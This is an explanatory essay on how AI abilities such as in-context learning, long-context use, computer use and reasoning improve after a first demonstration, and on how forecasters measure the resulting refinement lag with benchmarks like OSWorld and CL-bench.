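# How AI capabilities are refined after a landmark first demonstration, and what forecasters infer from it

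## What it means for an AI capability to be shown first and refined later

New AI abilities often appear in a weak form. A laboratory releases a system that can do something earlier systems could barely do or not do at all, but only slowly, with frequent errors, or on easy cases. Over the following months and years, that laboratory and its rivals make the ability more accurate, more dependable, broader and cheaper. Forecasters use how long this took in past cases to estimate how long it will take for the next ability.

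A recent example is the ability to operate ordinary computer programs. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could look at images of a screen, move the cursor, click and type (AI Agent Index, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*). Anthropic described the feature as "experimental" and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer tasks, while Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* put human skill at 70–75%. A little over sixteen months later, in March 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on a revised version of the test, OSWorld-Verified, against 72.4% for humans (The Next Web, 5 March 2026). Before applying this sixteen-month interval to another ability, a forecaster has to decide whether October 2024 and March 2026 are the right start and end points, and why the improvement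 took as long as it did.

### Terms from machine learning

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. The model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are numbers that give the strength of the connections between them. These weights largely determine the model's output for a given input. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

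Developers then adapt the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which change its weights. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, usually to suit the model to a particular task. Reinforcement learning uses rewards and penalties to strengthen whatever led to desirable outputs and weaken whatever led to undesirable ones.

In-context learning does not change a model's weights. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning famous, held 2,048 tokens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically filled it with 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by one unfinished example for the model to complete. Fine-tuning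 for a single task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

A benchmark, such as OSWorld, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems.

### Refinement and refinement lag

A *first demonstration* is the first public result showing that an AI system has an ability at all, however weakly. *Refinement* is the later improvement of that ability in accuracy, reliability, scope or cost. The *refinement lag* is the time from the first demonstration to a stated later standard. If the first demonstration falls on date *t*₀, and the first public system to meet standard *S* appears on date *t*(*S*), then the lag is

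*L*(*S*) = *t*(*S*) − *t*₀.

The refinement lag depends on *S*. The lag for computer use is undefined until someone specifies the test, score and conditions, because an ability improves along several dimensions and reaches a useful level on each at a different time.

Benchmarks usually report average accuracy, and the sixteen months above are a lag in that measure. Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed at a given task. Suppose that each succeeds in 90% of attempts. The first always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task. If a user tries each task five times, the first system will succeed all five times on 90% of tasks, but the second will do so on only 59% (0.9⁵).

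Reliability includes this difference and others, such as whether a system still works when a user rephrases the request. It can improve at a different rate from capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that two years of large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They used two benchmarks with a single software setup for each, so the size of the gap may differ on other benchmarks or setups.

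The range of tasks also widens slowly. At launch, Claude could not yet attempt common actions such as dragging and zooming. OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark, consists of 108 long workflows. In September 2026, half a year after GPT-5.4 exceeded the human score on the older test, the best score that the data company Snorkel AI listed for OSWorld 2.0 was 44.33%, for Anthropic's Opus 5.

Cost can vary widely between systems with the same score. In February 2026, *Context-Bench*, a test by the AI agent software company Letta, listed two versions of GPT-5.2 that both scored 83%. One cost $38.75 to run through the test and the other $83.47. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, cost $619.54 and scored 59%. A forecast of when an ability becomes useful therefore needs to include price as well as score, since a system that matches a skilled worker but costs several times the worker's wage will replace few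 workers.

How soon rivals can match an ability is a separate question. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a teacher, so it spreads an ability without advancing it. The leading laboratories also stay close by other means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, counts four major releases from four laboratories in 25 days at the end of 2025, each of which briefly led some benchmarks. That is evidence of similar overall strength. It is weaker evidence of how fast a laboratory can copy a particular new ability, because all four may have been working on the same things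 for months.

### How the choice of dates decides the answer

The same history yields very different lags, as the dates for GPT-3 and for computer use show.

| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | The model behind ChatGPT finishes training, early 2022 | Less than two years |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | ChatGPT opens to the public, November 2022 | Two and a half years |
| GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT opens to the public, November 2022 | About three to four years |
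| GPT-3, May 2020 | A model learns from context as well as a person does | More than six years, unfinished |
| Claude's computer use, October 2024 | A score above the human figure on OSWorld-Verified, March 2026 | About sixteen months |
| Claude's computer use, October 2024 | A near-perfect score on OSWorld 2.0 | Nearly two years, unfinished in September 2026 |

ChatGPT's release is an odd end point for timing the refinement of in-context learning, though it is well remembered and CREST's *ChatGPT*, a short reference entry, gives the month. OpenAI (2022) announced that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model that finished training early that year, using conversations written by human trainers and reinforcement learning from human rankings of answers. Those steps made the model easier to talk to, but they were not aimed at improving how well it picks up a new task from examples. The two and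 a half years measure the time from a research result to a popular product, so a forecaster who wants to know when the next ability will reach the public might reasonably use them. ChatGPT was still not reliable, however. OpenAI warned that it could fail on one phrasing of a question and answer correctly after a slight change of wording.

The other end point, learning from context as well as a person does, is closer to the GPT-3 paper's goal. Brown and colleagues pointed out that people can usually perform a new language task from a brief instruction or a few examples, and wanted language systems to have the same fluidity. But researchers now ask for more than this. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reserves "in-context learning" for learning simple task patterns from instructions and demonstrations, and uses "context learning" for the harder task of absorbing new knowledge from a text and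 reasoning with it. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, tests context learning. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, its tasks rest on material that cannot have appeared in a model's pretraining data, including fictional legal systems and invented game rules. The best model in the original tests, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses messy everyday material such as group chats, the best of ten models solved 19.3%.

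Both results date from the first months of 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. They also depend on a strict scoring rule. *CL-bench* has 1,899 tasks and 31,607 checks, about 17 per task, and a task counts as solved only if the answer passes all of its checks. If the checks were independent, a model that passed each one 92% of the time would solve only about 24% of the tasks. Real checks are not independent, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of GPT-5.1's true rate, but it shows that a change in the scoring rule alone could move the date when models are counted as having the capability by a year or more.

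AI sceptics have long been accused of moving the goalposts by raising their standards as systems improve. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) accepts that the complaint is often fair but defends some of the movement. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, and he concludes that his earlier idea of what such work requires was too narrow. This is a sound reason to revise a definition, but it makes a poor basis for measuring a lag, because a standard that rises with every advance is never met. Forecasters can avoid the problem by fixing the standard beforehand and measuring a separate lag for any harder standard adopted later.

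The starting date is also open to dispute, because landmark systems generally have weaker forerunners. Brown and colleagues, who created GPT-3, noted that in-context learning had already been tried with GPT-2 in 2019. They judged the results "far inferior to fine-tuning", with a score of 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Under a definition that says "at all, however weakly", 4% may well count. Computer use presents the same problem, because another model had already scored 7.7% on OSWorld when Claude scored 14.9%. Moving the start date back lengthens every lag, and there is no natural place to stop. Laboratories also hold systems privately before release, so the definition of a first demonstration requires a public result that outsiders can date.

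Even when people agree on the start and end points, the recorded scores may not be comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) started as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence. Benchmark versions did not always keep the same scale, testing procedures changed, and many observations came from a small number of sources. In the computer-use figures, for example, the first score is from OSWorld and the last is from OSWorld-Verified. The change of test could explain some of the rise from 14.9% to 75.0%, but the rise is too large for that to be the main cause. When a model passes a threshold by only two or three points, as GPT-5.4 passed the human score, a change of benchmark version could easily shift the crossing date by one model release.

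### What a forecaster needs from a precedent

Forecasters can measure the interval between a start and an end, but to forecast from it they also need a mechanism that explains its length and a reason to think the new case is similar.

The proposed mechanism for GPT-3 was scale. Language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion within a few years, and Brown and colleagues trained one with 175 billion to test whether in-context learning would improve with size. They found that it did. But scale does not explain all the progress since then. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. The years since 2020 therefore mix at least two mechanisms with different speeds, so a forecaster cannot estimate when a capability will be refined from the growth of computing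 power alone.

Computer use developed differently. Anthropic says it combined two skills Claude already had, interpreting images and using software tools, and trained the model on a few simple programs such as a calculator and a text editor. Claude then generalised to other software surprisingly quickly, though this rapid progress followed a breakthrough that had taken much trial and error. This is a developer's description of its own product, and no experiment separated the causes, but it suggests that the lag was short because most of the component skills existed at the first demonstration. An ability that lacks its component skills at that stage could take far longer to refine, so the sixteen months would be a bad guide to it.

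A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Patel, for instance, uses in-context learning as the precedent for continual learning, in which a model improves from experience after its release and keeps the improvement. With only one past case, a forecaster has one number and no idea how much such cases vary. Adding cases shows the variation, but each added case is likely to resemble the new one less.

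Sarma and colleagues discuss a more distant candidate for comparison, the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. They warn against assuming that AI will follow the same schedule, because software spreads through existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They also separate three stages: a capability exists, organisations put it to use, and society measurably changes. The decades of electrification belong to the last two stages, so a forecaster who puts them in the same class as the sixteen months of computer use is also averaging the time it took to rebuild factories with the time it took to raise a test score.

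Two biases make lags look shorter than they are in almost any class of this kind. People remember a demonstration as a landmark partly because the ability later matured, so promising demonstrations that led nowhere tend to be missing from the list. Unfinished cases are also missing, since they have no end date to record, but they still give a minimum lag. If models do not yet learn from context as well as people do, that lag is at least six years, and a forecaster who averages only the completed intervals leaves it out.

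## In-context learning from GPT-3 to 2026

### Before GPT-3

Systems that learn a new task without changing their weights are older than large language models. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained a small neural network on many learning problems until it could learn a new one from a stream of examples with its weights frozen. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. In 2016 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues trained a network that could sort pictures into unfamiliar categories after seeing one or a few labelled examples of each. Brown and colleagues cite both as related to their method.

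Both of these systems needed training data made up of many small tasks. But GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was trained only to predict the next word of web pages. Its developers found that it could translate, though badly, if they first showed it some English sentences paired with French ones. Its French-to-English output scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Fifteen months later, GPT-3 scored 39.2. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the score rose from 55 to 85 over the same period.

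### What GPT-3 could do in May 2020

Brown and colleagues published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and tested it in three set-ups. In the zero-shot one, the model received an instruction in plain English and the question to answer. One-shot added a worked example, and few-shot added as many examples as would fit in the model's 2,048-token context window.

LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, shows what examples in a prompt can do. The word can only be worked out from the passage as a whole. Nothing in the passage indicates that the answer should be a single word, so a language model also gives weight to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues therefore used a fill-in-the-blank format. The prompt began with completed examples, such as one about Alice going to see a friend, with the answer "Bob" after an arrow. It ended with an unfinished one: "George bought some baseball equipment,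 a ball, a glove, and a", followed by a blank and an arrow. The completed examples made a single word the most likely continuation. GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with many. With one example it was only 72.5%, perhaps because the model needed several to recognise the pattern.

To measure the effect of size, the team trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of text. The fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's LAMBADA score by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by 10%. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy, so larger models performed better overall and also made better use of the examples.

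The scores below are percentages or, for SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, a similar measure of overlap with the right answer. Most of the systems in the last column had been fine-tuned for the test they were scored on.

| Test | What it asks for | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
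| Natural Questions | Facts, often obscure | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Answers found in a passage | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic about a passage | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE-h | High-school English exam answers | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-3 beat the best earlier system on the first two tests and fell well short on the rest. It also failed at some tasks that look easy. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and the researchers found no phrasing of the prompt that helped. On ANLI, a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models performed at chance, but in the hardest round GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system.

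A high few-shot score can also come from knowledge the model already had. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% before it saw any examples, so most of its few-shot score came from facts stored in its weights. Examples helped much more on WebQuestions, another test of factual knowledge, raising the score from 14.4% to 41.5%. On the original Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they made almost no difference (88.3% without and 88.6% with). The gain from adding examples is a better measure of in-context learning than the final score, but it doesn't show whether the examples taught the task or merely showed what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning new tasks or recognising ones it had met in training.

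### How people judged it in 2020

Within days, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained in a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" that GPT-3 was a bigger GPT-2, with mediocre benchmark results for its size. Results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, give this view some support. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with about one five-hundredth as many parameters, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system reached 89.0.

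The independent writer Gwern Branwen drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. He cared less about individual scores than about two other findings. Performance was still improving at the largest model size, and the model could learn from a prompt although nobody had designed it to. He expected larger models to improve further. He also argued that although a good answer proves a model has some knowledge, a bad answer may only mean that the user wrote a bad prompt.

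The research community agreed more with Gwern. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, gave Brown and colleagues an Outstanding Paper award that year. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called the model's behaviour surprising, but noted that it had not overtaken systems trained for SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0 on those tests.

nostalgebraist had the better case for a company choosing a system in 2020, since a small fine-tuned model was cheaper and usually more accurate. Gwern made the better forecast, but several of the later gains came from new training methods, which no one could have predicted from the curves in the GPT-3 paper.

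### Fragile prompts, 2021 to 2023

The first follow-up studies showed how unstable the ability was. In *Calibrate Before Use* (February 2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify new ones as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the four examples made accuracy range from about 54%, close to guessing, to about 93%, close to the best systems of the time. They traced much of this variation to the model's bias towards answers that appeared near the end of the prompt, answers that appeared most often in it, and words that were common in its training data.

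"Calibrate Before Use" put a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the review would go and recorded the probability the model gave each label. It then adjusted the model's outputs so that the meaningless input gave every label the same probability. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points without retraining.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (April 2021), found the same sensitivity to order in models of every size they tried. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders, and an order that worked well for one model often failed with another, so they could not recommend one order for every model. But they found a way to pick promising orders for a particular model without extra labelled data.

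In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so that a prompt might label a glowing review "negative". Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks generally fell by no more than five points. The examples helped by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how the prompt was laid out. Brown and colleagues had left open whether models learn a new task from the examples or recognise a familiar one. On these tasks, the models seemed to be recognising more than learning.

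This answer did not hold for stronger models. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed every label in the prompt. Small models largely kept giving the usual answers, while the largest followed the reversed labels and called positive reviews negative. So how in-context learning worked had changed, as well as its accuracy, and a benchmark with ordinary labels would not have revealed the first change. All four studies describe models that are long out of use, and their effect sizes should not be assumed to apply to the systems of 2026.

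### Training models to follow instructions

The next improvement made examples in the prompt unnecessary for many purposes. In September 2021, Jason Wei, Maarten Bosma and colleagues at Google published *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as plain instructions, and called the result FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they held back every dataset of one type, such as translation, trained the model on the others, and tested it on the type it had not seen.

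When neither model was given examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On a few datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with examples. However, the same training helped only large models, and it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse on unseen types of tasks.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) described InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human-written answers and human rankings instead of existing datasets. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Evaluators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt about 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

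That last comparison shows how much of the gain came from training alone. It measures which answers people preferred on requests like those OpenAI's customers sent, and does not show that a small InstructGPT could learn an unfamiliar task from examples as well as GPT-3 could. The distinction hardly mattered to ordinary users, because they could now describe what they wanted and get a usable answer.

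### More examples in longer windows

GPT-3's context window held about 1,500 English words. OpenAI's GPT-4 offered up to 32,768 tokens in March 2023, Anthropic's Claude offered 100,000 that May, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a million in February 2024. The largest window had grown almost 500-fold in less than four years.

By 2024, researchers could put far more than 100 examples in a prompt. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (April 2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands, and accuracy rose well above the few-shot level on tasks from translation to mathematics. When they swapped the labels in a sentiment task, the model made mistakes with a few examples but learned the new labels when given many. On several tasks, many-shot prompting did about as well as fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues had introduced GPT-3 by noting that GPT-2's in-context results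 were far inferior to fine-tuning, so in-context learning took almost four years after GPT-3 to reach that standard on these tasks.

The million-token window also allowed an early comparison with a person. Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar of Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later in 2024, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues examined which parts of such material helped. Almost all the benefit in their tests came from the translated sentences, and very little from the grammatical explanations. So the models were still doing something close to GPT-3's few-shot learning, with more examples.

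### Advertised and usable length

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. In *Lost in the Middle* (July 2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last. When it was in the middle, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents.

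The usual test of a long context window at the time was needle-in-a-haystack, in which a model has to find one planted sentence in a long text. Most models passed it. In April 2024 Hsieh, Sun and colleagues published *RULER*, with harder tasks such as finding several items, following a chain of references and counting frequent words. All 17 models they tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed acceptably at that length. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, February 2025) removed the shared words that let a model match a question to the planted sentence. GPT-4o's score fell from 99% on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window.

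Models have since become much better at finding things in long texts. One current test, MRCR, hides several nearly identical requests in a very long conversation, such as requests for poems on the same subject, and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in autumn 2026, scored 100% with eight such requests in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. For this kind of lookup, usable length is now close to advertised length.

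Other uses of a long text remain harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of random words, about 128,000 tokens in total, and asked for a run of consecutive words that met some condition. In the easy version, each word in the run had to contain a certain string of letters. In a harder version, the words had to be in alphabetical order, which requires comparing each word with the next. The researchers could then add decoys, such as runs with two words swapped, or ask for the longest run in the list.

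Jain and Velingker tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on the basic tasks, but accuracy fell steeply as the tasks became harder. In one variation, the models had to find all the runs that met a condition instead of any one of them. The text contained only one such run, so the correct answer stayed the same. Most models still lost a lot of accuracy because they now had to rule out everything else, although Claude Opus 4.6 improved.

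*PredicateLongBench* separates finding a passage from checking a whole text, which older tests often mixed up. Its practical importance is less clear, because a short program can solve these tasks exactly, and an AI system with a programming tool could write one. The main tests also capped each model's output at 16,000 tokens, which left little room to check such a long list in writing. GPT-6 Astra is newer than all the models in the study.

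Developers have also begun to change how models manage their context windows. When a long job fills the window, the model usually summarises its work so far, and each summary loses detail. In its coding product Codex, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an experimental option to keep running notes and search its earlier windows. *Context Language Models* (2026) presents a method that lets a model decide when to edit its context. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research questions, a small model using the method scored 39.9%, against 37.7% with automatic summaries, and a larger model using it scored 59.4%. The smaller model made fewer edits than the larger one, and on a test of command-line work it made none in half the tasks. The benefit therefore depends partly on how well the model judges what to keep. Whether such notes amount to continual learning is a separate dispute.

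### Learning something new from a document

In February, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released *CL-bench* to measure context learning directly, which none of the tests so far does. Experts wrote 500 contexts, each with one to twelve tasks, and spent about 20 hours on each context. To stop models from relying on memory, they invented material, altered real facts, or drew on obscure and very recent sources. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

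One context is the manual for a fictional drone delivery company's control software. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that does not exist. The model should refuse to use that command and write a safe version of the delivery using only commands from the manual. Gemini 3 Pro identified the command as missing from the manual, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements and so failed the task.

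The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. They scored lowest, averaging 11.8%, when they had to work out a rule from data, such as measurements of electrons moving in a magnetic field. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, well behind the older GPT-5.1. Among failed answers, 55% to 66% ignored something relevant in the context and 60% to 66% misused something, with many doing both. The stronger models ignored less of the context but misused it about as often as the weaker ones.

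Test settings change these figures by a few points. Dou and colleagues got 23.7% from GPT-5.1 when it reasoned at length before answering and 21.2% when it reasoned briefly. *From Context to Skills* reports 21.1% for the same model and 11.1% for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released seven months before GPT-5.1. This ten-point gap is far larger than the effect of settings, so the ability was improving quickly in 2025, even though scores were low.

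*CL-bench Life*, from April 2026, tests models on group chats, bank statements, exercise logs and successive drafts of documents. The ten models solved an average of 13.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 19.3%. The hardest tasks used people's records of their own health, fitness or study, and no model solved more than 10.4% of these. In group conversations, the most common error was mistaking who held authority or responsibility. In one workplace chat, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the person who made the final decisions as a subordinate of the woman who had set up the channel.

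Long inputs explain less of this than one might expect. Every model Dou and colleagues examined did worse on *CL-bench* as the input grew, but GPT-5.4 did best on *CL-bench Life* when contexts were longest, above 32,000 tokens. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends this kind of test beyond text.

It is hard to tell from these benchmarks how far the models are from human ability. The headline results compare models only with one another and with a perfect score, not with people who read the same documents under the same conditions, and even a careful person might miss one of seventeen requirements. The grader is itself a language model, GPT-5.1, and manual checks of 100 answers on each benchmark found it accurate more than 90% of the time. Because an answer must meet every requirement to pass, small grading errors add up. If the grader had a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each requirement that an answer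 met, a flawless answer to a typical *CL-bench* task would pass only about 60% of the time. The highest achievable score may therefore be well below 100%.

### What models miss, and how much better prompting recovers

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why *CL-bench* scores were so low. GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning, met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. The researchers first tried twelve existing methods for searching, reorganising or rechecking the context. None improved the result by more than one point, so trouble finding information was not the main cause.

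They then sorted the requirements by type. About 55% concerned how the answer had to behave under the document's own rules, such as including a required warning label or following a set order of steps. Only 23% concerned the facts in the answer, and the rest were ambiguous. For example, if a manual requires a report to contain the flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" when an event number is missing from a log, a model that spots the missing number but omits the flag still fails. The user's question alone revealed fewer than a quarter of these rules about the answer's behavior, but nearly all of them were in the document.

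Most failed answers missed more than one requirement, so Zhong and colleagues overstate the point when they call most failures near misses. By their count, 281 tasks, about a fifth of all failures, failed on exactly one requirement. If all 281 had passed, the score would have risen to about 37%.

Their method has the model list the rules that a valid answer must obey, write the answer, check it against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, and the first step alone raised it to about 26%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 16.14% to 22.31%. When the researchers swapped the lists between tasks, scores fell below the starting point, so the gains did not come from the extra computation. In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues) still cited 28.14% as the best result on *CL-bench*.

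Qi and colleagues tested newer models on *CL-bench Life* and found the same weakness. In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation, then two messages later asks which moves would have been better. All four models answered in chess notation. Overall, the models met 81% of the requirements that the final request largely spelled out and 67% of the others.

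In their method, a model turns the request into a checklist and a set of questions about the context before answering. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Answering directly | With the questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 19.0% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 17.5% | 28.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 12.1% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 9.9% | 14.3% |

Much of the gain came from simple instructions. On GPT-6-Luna, a fixed set of instructions, such as to read every relevant part and include every item that qualifies, raised the score from 12.1% to 17.0% using a few thousand extra tokens. Checking the answer afterwards used more than half of the method's computation and brought no significant improvement in tasks solved. The instructions also match what a grader with a list of requirements rewards, so part of the gain may come from a better fit to the test.

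Both studies used the same tasks and grader, so their direct scores allow a rough comparison over time. Kimi K2.5 scored 13.2% in the spring, and Kimi K3 scored 19.0% in the autumn. Grok went from 11.9% with version 4.20 to 17.5% with version 4.7. Both gained almost six points in about half a year. GPT-6-Luna, however, scored lower than the older GPT-5.4. Qi and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so their results do not show the most that AI could do in late 2026.

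### What was good enough, and when

The table gives the time at which each aspect of in-context learning became good enough for a particular use, counted from May 2020.

| What the model takes from its context | Good enough for | When | Time since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form of a task, from 10 to 100 examples | Matching specialised systems on a few tests | May 2020 | None |
| A plain instruction, with no examples | Everyday writing and questions, with a person checking | Early 2022 | Under two years |
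| A grammar, word list and sample sentences | Translation into one rare language at a learner's level | Early 2024 | Under four years |
| Hundreds or thousands of examples | Replacing fine-tuning on some tasks | April 2024 | Almost four years |
| A particular passage among similar ones, in up to a million tokens | Looking things up in very long records | Autumn 2026 | Over six years |
| New rules and knowledge from a document | Drafts that a person corrects; the best *CL-bench* score is 28.14% | Unfinished | Over six years |
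| Facts scattered through everyday records | Drafts that a person corrects; Qi and colleagues reached 28.4% | Unfinished | Over six years |

The second column involves judgement, particularly in the last two rows, and the results can depend heavily on it. In *CL-bench Life*, for example, GPT-5.4 passes about 77% of the tasks instead of 19% if an answer has to meet only 60% of its requirements. A user who wants a first summary of a group chat might accept that lower standard, while one who wants correct monthly totals from a bank statement would not.

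Scale-up is the clearest explanation for the first row, since the eight GPT-3 models differed in little but size. It probably also explains much of why models had gone from ignoring reversed labels to following them by 2023, although the largest models of that time differed in more than size.

The result in the second row came from new training methods, since people preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Longer context windows required both more computing power and changes in how models process and train on long texts, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. In the last two rows, better prompting added between four and eleven points without changing the weights. A laboratory could make such gains permanent by training a model to list the rules before it answers.

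The scores in the last two rows are low in large part because the standard is higher. GPT-3 had to notice that a blank needed one word, whereas a model taking *CL-bench* may have to learn an invented legal system. The higher standard was not entirely new, since Brown and colleagues had already tested whether GPT-3 could use a made-up word after seeing its definition once.

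## Reasoning models and computer-using agents

In-context learning took almost four years to match fine-tuning on even some tasks. Two later abilities, reasoning and computer use, seem to have matured faster. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and within two years their successors were settling open problems in mathematics. Computer-using agents matched the human score on their main benchmark in about sixteen months. But how much faster these abilities matured depends on the starting dates, and there is a good case for dating reasoning from 2022.

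### Step-by-step prompting

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it has little chance to work out a hard question if it answers at once. If it first writes intermediate steps, it can use each one to produce the next. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in January 2022 by Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google, showed how much this helps. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 57% of a set of school arithmetic problems, up from 18% when the examples gave only the answers. Small models gained little or nothing.

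Four months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were unnecessary. When they added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, a GPT-3 model's accuracy on one arithmetic test rose from 18% to 79%. Both methods left the weights unchanged, so step-by-step reasoning began as a use of in-context learning. But the models tended to build on their own errors. They had learned mostly from finished texts, which rarely show someone noticing a mistake and starting again.

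### o1-preview and checkable answers

OpenAI then trained models to use such steps well. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, an exam for top US high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, its previous leading model, solved about a tenth of the problems, while o1-preview solved 44.6% and the full o1, released that December, solved 74.4%. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time spent reasoning. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, considered o1 the full realization of the "let's think step by step" idea because OpenAI had applied it in training as well as in use.

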